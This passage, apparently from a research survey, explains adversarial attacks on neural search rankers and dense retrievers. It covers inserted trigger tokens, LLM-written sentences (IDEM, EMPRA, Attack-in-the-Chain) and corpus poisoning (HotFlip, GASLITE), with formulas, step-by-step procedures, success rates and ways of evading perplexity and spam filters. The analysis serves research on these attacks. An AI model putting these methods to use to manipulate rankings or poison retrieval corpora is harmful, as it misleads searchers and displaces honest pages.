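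The attack is white-box, and the researchers tested it with 1 to 20 tokens on two BERT-base cross-encoders, one trained on ClueWeb09 web pages and the other on MS MARCO passages. Each query had 100 candidates. On MS MARCO, adding three tokens to the front of a passage moved those in the lower half of the list into the top three on average, and moved those in the upper half down to rank 94 or lower. Web pages, which are longer, were harder to move. One token produced 46% of the largest possible shift for them, five produced about 80%, and seven produced more than 90%. Random tokens had much less effect.

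About half of the tokens that promoted documents were query words, so the attack was partly keyword stuffing. Song and colleagues had ruled this out by banning those words. The demotions are better evidence of odd behaviour in the ranker, since no word should make a page irrelevant to every query.

Wang and colleagues also compared positions on ClueWeb09. Tokens at the front moved documents much further than tokens in the middle, at the end, at random positions or even where the original tokens had the largest gradients. BERT's limit of 512 tokens does not explain the difference, because the experiment considered only the part of each document within that limit. The researchers suggest that BERT rankers learn to give more weight to opening words, but did not test this. That would be reasonable to learn from web pages, which tend to state their subject in the title and first lines. Attackers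 have a further reason to use the front, because text beyond the limit has no effect.

### Words that keep coming back

The attack chose the same tokens for unrelated queries. "Acceptable" lowered the scores of top-ranked pages for many ClueWeb09 queries, whether the attack added it at the front or replaced a token elsewhere with it. Adding the five most frequent demoting tokens to every top-ranked document lowered their ranks by an average of 83 places, slightly more than the global attack's 79. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" often raised scores, and the global promotion set included "earthquakes", "childbirth" and "Wikipedia".

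Many of the promoting words concern nature, religion, ethnicity or medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two rankers may have inherited these preferences from the pretrained BERT they both started from, or that the ranking data may favour these subjects. Medical words were especially common in the MS MARCO attacks, and about 24 of the 200 ClueWeb09 queries concerned diseases. If relevant training documents often mention certain subjects, a ranker could learn to reward words about them whatever the query.

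However, the recurring words were not frequent in the collection, and they were poor predictors of whether a document was relevant. This counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the ranker memorized words that usually appear in relevant documents. Training the same ranker from a different pretrained network, or on data without those subjects, would help separate the two causes. The study did neither, so although the recurring words are evidence of a learned bias, its origin is unknown.

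### Triggers for a hidden ranker

Both attacks described so far need the ranker's weights. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that doesn't, called Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger (PAT). The attacker sees only ranked lists and trains a surrogate on pairs of passages from them. The surrogate shared 77.0% of its top ten with MiniLM and 71.3% with BERT-Large, the two hidden rankers.

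PAT compares the target passage p with an "anchor" A, made by joining the three top-ranked passages. It looks for a trigger t that solves

minimize L_R(q, t ⊕ p, A)

where ⊕ means inserting the trigger into the passage. The loss L_R is low when the surrogate scores the passage with its trigger above the anchor. PAT builds the trigger one token at a time. A language model proposes probabilities for the next token, and gradient steps on the loss shift them towards tokens that help the ranking. PAT then scores the leading candidates by

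s(q, t) + λ₁ · log P(t) + λ₂ · f(p, t)

Here s is the surrogate's relevance score, P(t) is the language model's probability for the trigger, and f is a separate BERT model's probability that the trigger continues the passage. The second term rewards fluency, and the third rewards coherence with the passage. In the experiments, λ₁ was 0.1, λ₂ was 0.8, and a beam search kept the ten best partial triggers.

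Unlike PRADA, PAT doesn't test its edits on the hidden ranker, so a website owner with a trained surrogate would need to change the page only once. Training the surrogate still takes many ranked lists, which the researchers collected with the MS MARCO development queries.

For each of 100 queries from TREC 2019, the researchers inserted six-token triggers at the front of the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages. PAT raised 93.8% of these passages with BERT-Large and 92.2% with MiniLM, by an average of 417 and 373 places. Moving the passages to random positions in the list would have raised nearly all of them, with an average gain of about 497 places. PAT did somewhat better than random placement at the top of the list, bringing 21.6% of the passages into BERT-Large's top 100 and 15.2% into MiniLM's, compared with 10% for random placement.

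The imitation step made the triggers more effective. Triggers from the surrogate brought 10.2% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 2.4% for triggers from a similar BERT ranker trained only on public MS MARCO data. Plain HotFlip brought at most 0.2% of passages into the top 100 of either hidden ranker. Lack of access cannot be the main reason for the low rate, because HotFlip reached only 0.5% to 0.6% on the surrogates, whose gradients it could use. Wang and colleagues got much better results, probably in part because they used a beam search and started from passages already in the top 100.

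Placing the triggers at the front was also less important for PAT. Moving them from the front to the end of the passage raised the share of passages in MiniLM's top 100 from 15.2% to 17.2%, or ten passages out of 500. Without the fluency and coherence terms, the same move lowered the share from 33.4% to 24.0%. The coherence term may explain the contrast, since it favours text that could follow the passage, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

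### What fluency costs

Removing PAT's constraints shows how much they weaken the attack. The table's middle columns give the share of passages that reached each ranker's top 100. For each method, three annotators rated the fluency of 50 triggers made for MiniLM and judged whether each passage looked normal with the trigger in front.

| Inserted text | BERT-Large | MiniLM | Fluency, out of 5 | Judged normal |
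|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, no constraints | 40.0% | 33.4% | 2.68 | 12% |
| Trigger, coherence only | 31.2% | 20.4% | 3.18 | 14% |
| Trigger, fluency only | 32.2% | 29.4% | 3.62 | 14% |
| Trigger, both constraints | 21.6% | 15.2% | 4.35 | 70% |
| The query itself | 91.2% | 89.8% | 4.78 | 10% |

Together, the two constraints roughly halved the attack's strength, and neither alone made passages look normal. The paper's headline claim that PAT lifts nearly 40% of passages into the top 100 matches only the results for unconstrained triggers, which annotators usually noticed. The 70% is also hard to interpret because the annotators' ratings include no figure for unaltered passages.

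Even the constrained triggers can look strange. For the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", the target was a passage about the French and Indian War, originally at rank 998. The unconstrained trigger "this type known protovolf" raised it to rank 14, and the fully constrained "is known as torvolf" raised it to rank 65. Both triggers imitate the misspelled name in the query and are out of place in a history passage.

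Pasting the query into a document is still more effective than any of these triggers. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* later compared attacks on a BERT ranker with 100 candidates, allowing each attack 25 words. Keyword stuffing moved 84.3% of documents from between ranks 30 and 60 into the top ten, compared with 78.1% for PAT and 69.3% for PRADA. PAT's only advantage over stuffing is therefore that it is harder to detect. Depending on its threshold, the term-spam detector flagged 4% to 86% of PAT's passages and 28% to 98% of those with a pasted query.

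Requiring fluent text may weaken an attack less when the attacker lacks the ranker's weights. When Liu and colleagues generated semantic collisions on their own BERT ranker, aggressive ones brought 13.4% of passages into its top 100 and natural ones 9.1%. On BERT-Large, the same aggressive collisions brought in only 1.8%, compared with 8.2% for the natural ones. The natural ones may have transferred better because they rely on associations that several models share, whereas gibberish exploits quirks of one model. PAT's own triggers do not fit this pattern, since the unconstrained ones remained the strongest on both hidden rankers.

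## Adding fluent sentences to a document

Odd tokens and misfitting synonyms are easy to catch, because a program can measure how unlikely a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, a language model's perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to compute the perplexity of passages ranked between 51 and 100. The original passages averaged 37.3, which means that predicting each next token was, on average, about as uncertain as choosing among 37 equally likely ones. PRADA's synonyms raised the average to 94.4, PAT's triggers to 50.9, and tokens chosen by HotFlip to 107.9. A search engine could filter out many of these edits by setting a ceiling on perplexity.

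Attackers therefore began adding whole sentences written by language models. This leaves the rest of the page unchanged, so the travel agency's offer stays word for word. The added sentences can also introduce new information, which synonyms can't.

### Writing a sentence to fit

Chen and colleagues' IDEM attack uses BART, a language model trained to restore missing stretches of text. The attacker gives BART the query, then the words "It is known that" followed by a blank, then the target document. BART fills the blank with text that fits between the query and the document and therefore tends to mention both. This step does not use the ranker. The attacker samples many fillings, discards those longer than 12 words, and keeps up to 500.

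IDEM then tries each sentence at the start, at the end and in every gap between the document's own sentences. A passage of four sentences has five such places, so 500 sentences give 2,500 versions. Each version gets the score

α · coh + (1 − α) · rel

where rel is the surrogate's relevance score and coh is coherence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Coherence is BERT's estimate, as in PAT, of how likely one text is to follow another. For a sentence in the middle, coh is the average of BERT's judgements on the joins before and after it.

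Suppose BART offers the travel agency two sentences, which IDEM scores for coherence and relevance without checking whether they are true. In this invented example, "Passport renewal time is six to eight weeks" has a coherence of 0.50 and a relevance of 0.90, while "Many clients renew their passports before the summer" has a coherence of 0.95 and a relevance of 0.60. If α is 0.5, the second sentence scores higher, 0.775 to 0.70. If α is 0.1, the first scores higher, 0.86 to 0.635. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for passages ranked 51 to 100 and 0.1 for the bottom five of 1,000, so coherence counted for little in the passages that needed the largest boost.

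EMPRA, which Bigdeli and colleagues describe in *EMPRA*, starts from the target's own sentences instead of a blank. It turns a sentence S into a vector E and picks an anchor text A. The anchor can be the query, the top-ranked document, or the sentence in that document most similar to S. Each step moves the vector a little towards the anchor's:

E ← E + η · clip(∇cos(E, E(A)), −ε, ε)

Here cos is cosine similarity, and clip limits each coordinate of the gradient of cos to between −ε and ε. With η at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, no coordinate can move by more than 0.001 in one step or 0.025 over the 25 steps. This limit is meant to keep the result close in meaning to the original sentence. A second model turns the moved vector back into words. It generates a sentence, computes that sentence's vector and revises the wording to bring the vector closer to the intended one.

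EMPRA chooses among the resulting sentences and positions much as IDEM does. With three anchors, a four-sentence passage yields only 12 candidate sentences, but some of them draw on the top-ranked document. EMPRA does not limit their length. In one published example, its sentence has 21 words, while IDEM's for the same passage has eight.

### How far one sentence lifts a passage

Bigdeli and colleagues used the same hidden ranker and selection of targets as Chen and colleagues, so one table can show both sets of results. It gives the share of passages ranked 51 to 100 that reached the top ten. The three middle columns differ in how many queries the attacker sent to the hidden ranker to train a surrogate. When the attacker sent none, the surrogate was a BERT ranker trained on the public dataset Natural Questions.

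| Edit | 6,837 queries | 200 queries | No queries | Perplexity (6,837 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query pasted at the front | 86.9% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 45.4 |
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 94.4 |
| HotFlip tokens at the front | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% | 107.9 |
| PAT | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% | 50.9 |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 36.4 |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 83.1% | 74.3% | 34.4 |

EMPRA's headline claim that almost 96% of documents ranked 51 to 100 reached the top ten comes from the 95.6% result. That result was measured on 5,000 MS MARCO passages, five for each of 1,000 queries, taken from a MiniLM cross-encoder's ranking of BM25's top 1,000. The attacker knew the query and had the best of the surrogates. EMPRA writes its sentences without a surrogate but relies on one to choose among them, although Bigdeli and colleagues describe the attack as independent of surrogates.

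EMPRA brought between 74.3% and 85.2% of the passages into the top ten when it used one of four generic rankers that had learned nothing from the hidden ranker. Pasting in the query did slightly better and needs no model. Without access to the hidden ranker, EMPRA's advantage is therefore stealth, since a filter cannot find its sentence by looking for the exact query. The generic ranker that was best at search gave the weakest attack, while one that ranked passages less accurately than BM25 brought 84.4% into the top ten, so a model's search accuracy is a poor predictor of its usefulness to an attacker.

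Both sentence attacks lose much less effectiveness than HotFlip or PAT when the surrogate gets worse. The surrogate trained on Natural Questions shared only 27.3% of its top ten with the hidden ranker, hardly more than BM25's 22.8%. But the sentence attacks use the surrogate only to pick a ready-made sentence that sounds like an answer to the query, whereas HotFlip and PAT use it to build the text itself. Working with whole sentences is also faster. On one graphics card, IDEM with 100 candidate sentences took 11.3 hours to edit 5,000 passages, while HotFlip took nearly 800 hours.

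Chen and colleagues argue that IDEM is harder to detect because its sentence can appear anywhere in the document. But with the best surrogate, IDEM put 84% of its sentences at the front, where earlier attacks had put their tokens. The positions spread out only with the Natural Questions ranker, with 22% of sentences at the front.

### Whether anyone notices

Automatic grammar checks barely distinguish documents with added fluent sentences from the originals. Bigdeli and colleagues ran 32 documents per attack through a classifier trained to spot unacceptable English. It flagged 28% of the documents edited by IDEM or EMPRA, compared with 22% of the originals and 94% of the documents with HotFlip tokens.

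The human tests are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged 78% of IDEM's passages normal when it chose from 100 sentences and 64% when it chose from 500, compared with 69% of the originals. Agreement between annotators on the 100-sentence passages was close to chance. In the EMPRA study, annotators accepted 59% of EMPRA's documents but only half of the originals, so their judgments can't show whether an attack is invisible.

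*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* offers a better test, because its annotators accepted 90% of the original documents. They accepted 79% of the documents edited by IDEM. The term-spam detector also flagged more of IDEM's documents (17% to 73%) than PAT's (9% to 50%), because BART freely repeats query words.

### Mixing and staging edits

The same study introduced RL-MARA, which combines edits of three sizes. It can swap single words as PRADA does, use BART to rewrite phrases of two to five words, or replace a sentence with a PAT trigger of six to ten words. Its edits may total at most 25 words. There are far too many possible combinations to try them all, so the researchers trained two networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. One network marks each place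 in the document as suited to a word, phrase or sentence edit, or to none. The other picks edits one at a time until it reaches the 25-word limit.

If an edit lowers the surrogate's score, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

(rise in score) / (words changed) + 0.2 · (similarity + fluency)

ChatGPT rates similarity to the original and fluency, each from 0 to 1. The first term divides the increase in score by the number of words, so a nine-word trigger has to raise the score nine times as much as a one-word swap to earn the same value. Annotators accepted 87% of the edited documents as normal when the second term was included and 58% when it was left out.

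Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-in-the-Chain*, drop the surrogate and let an LLM do the editing in five rounds. In each round the attack draws 20 documents from those above the target, taking a document at rank r with probability proportional to 1/r². The LLM reads their titles and first three sentences and picks five as anchors. For each anchor it then writes a new version of the target that works in some of the anchor's phrases. The attacker submits all five versions to the hidden ranker and keeps the one that ranks highest. The number of words to change depends on the distance to the anchor:

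25 · (current rank − anchor's rank) / original rank

If the travel agency's page starts at rank 80 and the anchor is at rank 16, the LLM may change 20 words. If the page then reaches rank 16 and the next anchor is at rank 4, the LLM may change about four more. The total allowance stays within 25 words as long as each round lifts the page at least as high as its anchor. If a round falls short, the formula permits more.

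Both studies attacked a BERT ranker with 100 candidates per query, this time on full MS MARCO documents. They report identical results for the baselines they have in common, so the two attacks can be compared directly. The table gives the share of documents that reached the top ten.

| Attack | From ranks 30 to 60 | From the bottom five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | 84.3% | 23.6% |
| IDEM | 85.6% | 25.8% |
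| RL-MARA, one size of edit per document | 82.6% | 23.9% |
| RL-MARA | 90.2% | 36.9% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain, top five documents as anchors | 85.2% | 23.0% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain, GPT-3.5 | 94.9% | 39.1% |

IDEM does hardly better than keyword stuffing on full documents, probably because a 12-word sentence is a much smaller share of a document than of a passage. RL-MARA gains most from combining edits of different sizes. Attack-in-the-Chain depends on letting the LLM choose its anchor documents, perhaps because the best documents have too little in common with a poor one for their phrases to fit. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 92.3% and 34.0%, nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

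The two studies also attacked RankLLM, which, despite its name, is a DeBERTa network trained to reproduce ChatGPT's rankings. Attack-in-the-Chain moved 87.5% of RankLLM's middle-ranked documents into the top ten, so learning from an LLM's judgements gave only modest protection. The result does not show how well an LLM ranker would resist the attack.

### Adding an advertisement without losing rank

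The attacks above add text to gain rank. The owner of a page that already ranks well may instead want to add text unrelated to the query, such as an advertisement, without losing rank. In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) tested how much such text lowers a passage's rank. They took the top 100 passages for each of the 43 TREC 2019 queries and added to each passage one sentence promoting a product or country, such as Finlandia vodka or Honda motorcycles. Some of the sentences were stock phrases that Wikipedia editors had rejected as promotional. Llama-2 or GPT-3.5 generated the others from the passage, with instructions to use its keywords. The attacker doesn't need to know the query to add either kind.

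The table shows the average number of places lost with BM25, two dense retrievers (ColBERT and Contriever), and monoT5.

| Ranker | Stock phrase, start | Stock phrase, end | GPT-3.5 sentence, start | GPT-3.5 sentence, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| ColBERT | 9.6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| monoT5 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Contriever | 12.3 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 3.1 |

BM25 ignores word order, so the advertisement lowers a passage's score by the same amount wherever it appears. The score falls because the advertisement adds length but few query words, and BM25 corrects for length. The neural rankers lower a passage much less if the advertisement comes last. The average drop is then small, and many passages did not drop at all. If ties were rare, the preference scores reported for monoT5 imply that about 37% of passages scored higher with the GPT-3.5 sentence at the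 end than without it.

Parry and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network interprets each part of a text in the light of the others, so that a relevant sentence lends some of its relevance to whatever follows. They call this attention bleed-through. If t₁ is more relevant to the query than t₀, it predicts that

S(q, t₁ ⊕ t₀) > S(q, t₀ ⊕ t₁)

One experiment placed an advertisement directly before or after a passage's most relevant sentence. With monoT5 as the ranker and text from GPT-3.5, passages dropped an average of 6.8 places when the advertisement came before that sentence and 2.9 places when it came after. The order clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show why, because it didn't include an analysis of the network's internals. A learned preference for passages with relevant openings would produce much the same result.

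The method cannot raise a page's rank. Some of the generated sentences are absurd, such as one claiming that Finlandia vodka "helps you create the perfect plastic bag" for sous vide cooking. Others could do harm, such as one the model added to a passage on high blood pressure, saying that the vodka may help readers relax after managing their condition. Parry and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine this method with one that raises rank, for example by putting an IDEM sentence at the front of a page and an advertisement at the end.

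### What each attack requires

| Attack | What the attacker must see | Queries to the hidden ranker | Size of edit | Change to the page's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEM | the query, and ranked lists if training a surrogate | 6,837, 200 or none | one sentence, about 12 words at most | original text intact, new claim added |
| EMPRA | the same, plus the top-ranked document | as for IDEM, plus one to see the top result | one sentence, no set limit | original text intact, new claim added |
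| RL-MARA | the query and many ranked lists | thousands, to train the surrogate | up to 25 words in several places | can replace original phrases and sentences |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | the query, and the new ranking after each edit | 25 per document | about 25 words in several places | can alter original statements |
| Promotional sentence | only the page | none | one sentence | original text intact, advertisement added |

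Liu and colleagues report an average of 25.0 queries per document for Attack-in-the-Chain, 72.4 for IDEM, 74.8 for PAT and 218.4 for PRADA. These averages favour methods that train a surrogate when there are many target documents, because the training queries are shared among them. The travel agency has only one page, so it would need all the training queries for that page alone. With Attack-in-the-Chain, it would have to wait for the search engine to re-index the page 25 times. With EMPRA or IDEM with a public ranker, it would need to edit the page only once, but it would be less likely to succeed.

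Edits inside existing sentences can also change what a page claims. For the query "treating tension headaches medication", Attack-in-the-Chain raised a page about headache locations from rank 98 to rank 2. The original page attributed headaches to overactivity of, or problems with, structures in the head, but the edited version gives "strain or pressure" as a cause.

### When the added sentence is an improvement

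Suppose the travel agency adds "Routine renewals take four to six weeks" to its page. If this is true, the page now answers a query that it didn't answer before, and a search engine should rank it higher. Parry and colleagues also inserted text from passages that assessors had judged relevant to the query. Inserting this text at the front of a passage raised the passage's rank by 17 to 18 places on average with the three neural rankers. Rewarding relevant text is desirable, but any ranker that does so will also reward a sentence that merely resembles an answer.

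The published examples of sentence attacks are largely of the second kind. For a query about the age at which a baby can ride in a carrier on a parent's back, IDEM moved a passage from rank 88 to first place by adding "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5". Adding "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling" instead moved the same passage to rank 9. For the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", IDEM added a sentence saying that children cannot, which raised a passage from rank 91 to second place. EMPRA raised the same passage to first place with a sentence saying that during pregnancy "anyone can take a prenatal vitamin". The ranker scored both sentences as good answers but cannot check whether either is true.

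Even a true sentence can mislead a search engine about the rest of the page. The agency might state the correct renewal time in its first line, follow it with a long sales pitch, and displace a government page that also explains the forms and fees. Judging whether searchers are worse off therefore requires comparing the edited page with the one it displaced.

The attack studies measured similarity, fluency and whether text looked altered, none of which can separate a true answer from a false one. The researchers also didn't have assessors regrade the edited documents for relevance, so their success rates include real improvements as well as manipulation. Assessors could grade each document before and after the edit and check the added claim separately. An attack would then count as successful only if the rank rose and either the grade did not or the added claim was false.

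## Planting passages for dense retrievers to find

A dense retriever computes each passage's vector before any query arrives, so a single passage's vector can be close to those of many queries. In corpus poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding passages to the collection, without changing the retriever or anyone else's pages. The attack is possible wherever outsiders can contribute text, as on Wikipedia or Reddit. It would suit the travel agency, which wants to appear for every question about passports but does not know how people will word them.

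### One passage for a group of queries

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, assume that the attacker has the retriever's weights and a sample of the queries that people type. For a group of queries Q, they look for the passage a that solves

maximize (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} E_q(q) · E_p(a)

where E_q and E_p are the networks that turn queries and passages into vectors. The sum adds up the dot products between the passage's vector and each query's vector, so the passage that solves the problem has the highest average similarity to the group. The attack has four steps:

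1. Turn the training queries into vectors and divide them into clusters with k-means, a procedure that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its cluster, and repeats.
2. For each cluster, start with a random passage from the collection, 50 tokens long.
3. Pick one token at random and use HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 100 replacements. Compute the true average similarity for each of them on a batch of 64 queries, and make the best swap if it helps. Repeat this 5,000 times.
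4. Add the finished passages to the collection, one per cluster, and search it with queries that played no part in the training.

An attack on a test query succeeds if at least one planted passage appears in the top 20 results. The passages are mostly gibberish with a few words related to the topic. One that targeted questions about basketball contained "rookie", "bulls" and "russell" among dozens of unrelated words.

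### Dot product and cosine similarity

In this invented example, vectors have two dimensions. The query "passport renewal time" has the vector (1, 0) and "lost passport abroad" has (0.6, 0.8), so their mean is (0.8, 0.4). A different legitimate page answers each query. The agency plants a passage whose vector is twice the mean, (1.6, 0.8).

| Passage | Vector | Dot product, renewal | Dot product, lost | Cosine, renewal | Cosine, lost |
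|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest page on renewals | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Honest page on lost passports | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Planted passage | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors multiplied by their lengths. With this measure, the planted passage ranks first for both queries, although each honest page is closer in direction to its own query. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the planted passage ranks second for both, and lengthening its vector would not help. Second place would still count as a success in these studies. The passage would rank first under cosine similarity if the honest pages had cosines below 0.89, or if the two queries were closer together, because their mean would then be closer to each of them.

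The attacker can't set a vector's length freely, because the vector has to come from an actual text. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) compared the vector lengths of planted and normal passages in two retrievers that use the dot product. With Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, the vectors of planted passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal ones. With Dragon+, a stronger and more recent retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. Contriever was also far easier to attack.

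Zhong and colleagues tested the role of vector length by capping Contriever's passage vectors at a length of 1.75. The success rate of 50 planted passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's top-20 accuracy without an attack fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Those passages evidently depended on their long vectors. However, the researchers do not report optimizing new passages with the cap in place, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

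### Results by retriever

The table shows success rates on test queries from Natural Questions, whose collection has about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The last two columns come from Li and colleagues, who reran the original code and wrote a faster version.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50, original code rerun | 50, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
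| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |

All of these retrievers except plain Contriever were trained on labelled pairs. A single passage had almost no effect on DPR or ANCE, but an attacker can cover more clusters by adding more passages. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the test queries for every retriever.

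The rerun mostly agreed with the original results. The large exception is Contriever-MS, which is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO. One passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries, compared with the published 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typo and asked the original authors about it, but had received no reply. A single typo wouldn't explain the difference, because all six published figures for this retriever, across two datasets, are lower than the new ones.

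The 50 passages that Zhong and colleagues made for Contriever from Natural Questions also worked in other collections. They succeeded on 94.1% of questions about finance, 97.2% of questions from the online forum Quora and 76.1% of searches for scientific papers. They also succeeded on every query in a collection of 5.2 million, so the main reason cannot be that 50 passages are a larger share of a small collection.

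A further test suggests why the attack transfers. For each query, the researchers planted only the passage whose cluster matched it best, and success on scientific papers fell from 76.1% to 28.6%. Many queries must have been retrieving passages made for other clusters, as one would expect if long vectors score well with almost anything. These transfer results are all for Contriever, and the attack would probably transfer less well with other retrievers.

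An attacker usually wants to spread a readable message. Zhong and colleagues, again attacking Contriever, kept a false claim about the government at the front of each passage and optimized only the tokens after it. One passage succeeded on 11.7% of queries, and a set of ten succeeded on 59.6%.

Two other kinds of retriever were more resistant. ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token, and 50 planted passages succeeded against it on 11.5% of queries, or 20.1% when the passages were five times as long. No planted passage succeeded against BM25. The best one for a group of queries was the word "what" repeated 50 times, which failed because BM25 gives little weight to common words or to repetition.

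### Searching for better tokens

The original code took about four hours to make one passage on Li and colleagues' hardware, and their version takes 15 minutes. Much of the saving comes from replacing each batch of queries with its mean vector q̄, because

(1/|Q|) Σ q · a = q̄ · a

In the example above, the planted passage's dot product with the mean is 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6, the same as its average dot product with the two queries. The program therefore needs only one comparison per candidate token instead of 64, in principle without losing accuracy.

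*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) changes how HotFlip chooses candidate replacements. As Zhong and colleagues used it, HotFlip picks one position at random and tries many tokens there, so it can waste steps on a position that it can't improve. Approximate greedy gradient descent spreads the same number of trials over the whole passage. With a 30-token passage and 150 trials, it tries the five most promising replacements at every position and makes the best swap. If none helps, it tries the next five at each position.

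With ANCE, one passage made this way succeeded on 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip. On the other retrievers the gain was small or, in one case, slightly negative. These rates look far higher than the 1.0% that Zhong and colleagues reported for one passage against ANCE, but Su and colleagues retrieved from only 10,000 randomly sampled passages instead of the full collection, so a planted passage had much less competition. Even a search that drew its candidate tokens at random succeeded on 31.0% of queries.

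### Without the weights or the queries

Planted passages rarely work on any retriever except the one the attacker optimized them for. Li and colleagues tested passages optimized for each of seven retrievers on the other six, and most success rates were 0.0%. Zhong and colleagues found that even passages made for Contriever almost never worked on Contriever-MS. An attacker without the weights therefore needs a good surrogate or a different method. But many search systems use public retrievers, whose weights anyone can download, so the white-box assumption is more realistic here than for a commercial search engine's private model.

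The attack can work without a set of queries. Li and colleagues clustered the collection's passages instead, then optimized one planted passage for each cluster. On two small collections, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, or about one in the first and six in the second, succeeded on more than 80% of queries with Contriever and Contriever-MS. The same attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

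Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also do without queries, but their goal is to fill the results with useless text. They start from an existing document and look for a different text with nearly the same vector. First they train a network to recover a document's words from the vectors that the retriever computes for its tokens, which it does with about 99% accuracy. A second, small network φ then changes those vectors e so as to minimize

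MSE(φ(e), e) − min(CE, λ)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the old and new vectors, so the first term keeps them close. CE, the cross-entropy, is high when the words recovered from the new vectors differ from the original words. Without the cap λ, set to 5, the search could keep making the words more different no matter how far the new vectors moved from the old ones. The method changes all the tokens together, whereas HotFlip swaps one at a time.

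On the TREC 2019 queries, this took about two minutes per document, compared with eight and a half for the fast version of HotFlip. The average perplexity was 189 instead of 6,033, so the text would be harder to filter out. (These values come from a different language model than the perplexities quoted earlier, so the two sets are not comparable.)

Li, Lupart and colleagues describe the two attacks as about equally effective, but HotFlip put more documents into the top ten on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, it did so for 77.3% of queries, compared with 49.0% for the new method. They count an attack as successful if the planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document. By this measure, the new method did better on four datasets and HotFlip did better on Natural Questions and Quora. Success is easy when a query has many relevant documents. The new method succeeded on 98.4%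 of TREC 2019 queries, which have an average of 95 relevant documents each, and on 4.3% of Quora queries, which average fewer than two.

### How much the attacker knows about the queries

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents GASLITE, an attack that keeps the attacker's message at the front of the passage and optimizes 100 tokens after it. Like Li and colleagues' attack, it aims for the mean of the query vectors. It estimates the effect of each token swap by averaging gradients over 50 slightly different versions of the text, and it changes up to 20 positions in each round.

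GASLITE also corrects the unrealistic assumption in earlier tests that attackers can choose the exact tokens a retriever processes. Attackers can only publish text, and when optimized tokens are turned into text and the retriever splits that text into tokens again, the tokens may change. GASLITE discards any swap that would change in this way. Zhong and colleagues' method does not, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason it did badly in their tests. With a known query and one planted passage, the method reached the top ten only 35.3% of the time on E5, a widely used retriever, while repeating the query after the message worked 58.8% of the time.

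They tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, with three levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | GASLITE's result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | first place for every query, on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, with a sample of queries about it | 10 | top ten for more than half of new queries on the topic, on six of nine retrievers |
| Only a sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | top ten for 5% to 20% of new queries, on most retrievers |

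The middle row is closest to what a business would want, and its ten passages are about 0.0001% of the collection. In one experiment, the collection included many passages promoting real brands, and the attacker added advertisements for an invented phone that "deletes your most important photos". Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten for questions from people looking for a phone. With optimized tokens added, at least one copy reached the top ten for 76.2% of questions the attacker had not seen. The retriever, E5, uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so the attack doesn't depend on long vectors.

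As the third row shows, one fixed vector can't be close to every query when the queries are about unrelated subjects and point in different directions, unless the retriever allows very long vectors. Contriever does, and one passage reached the top ten for every query on a topic.

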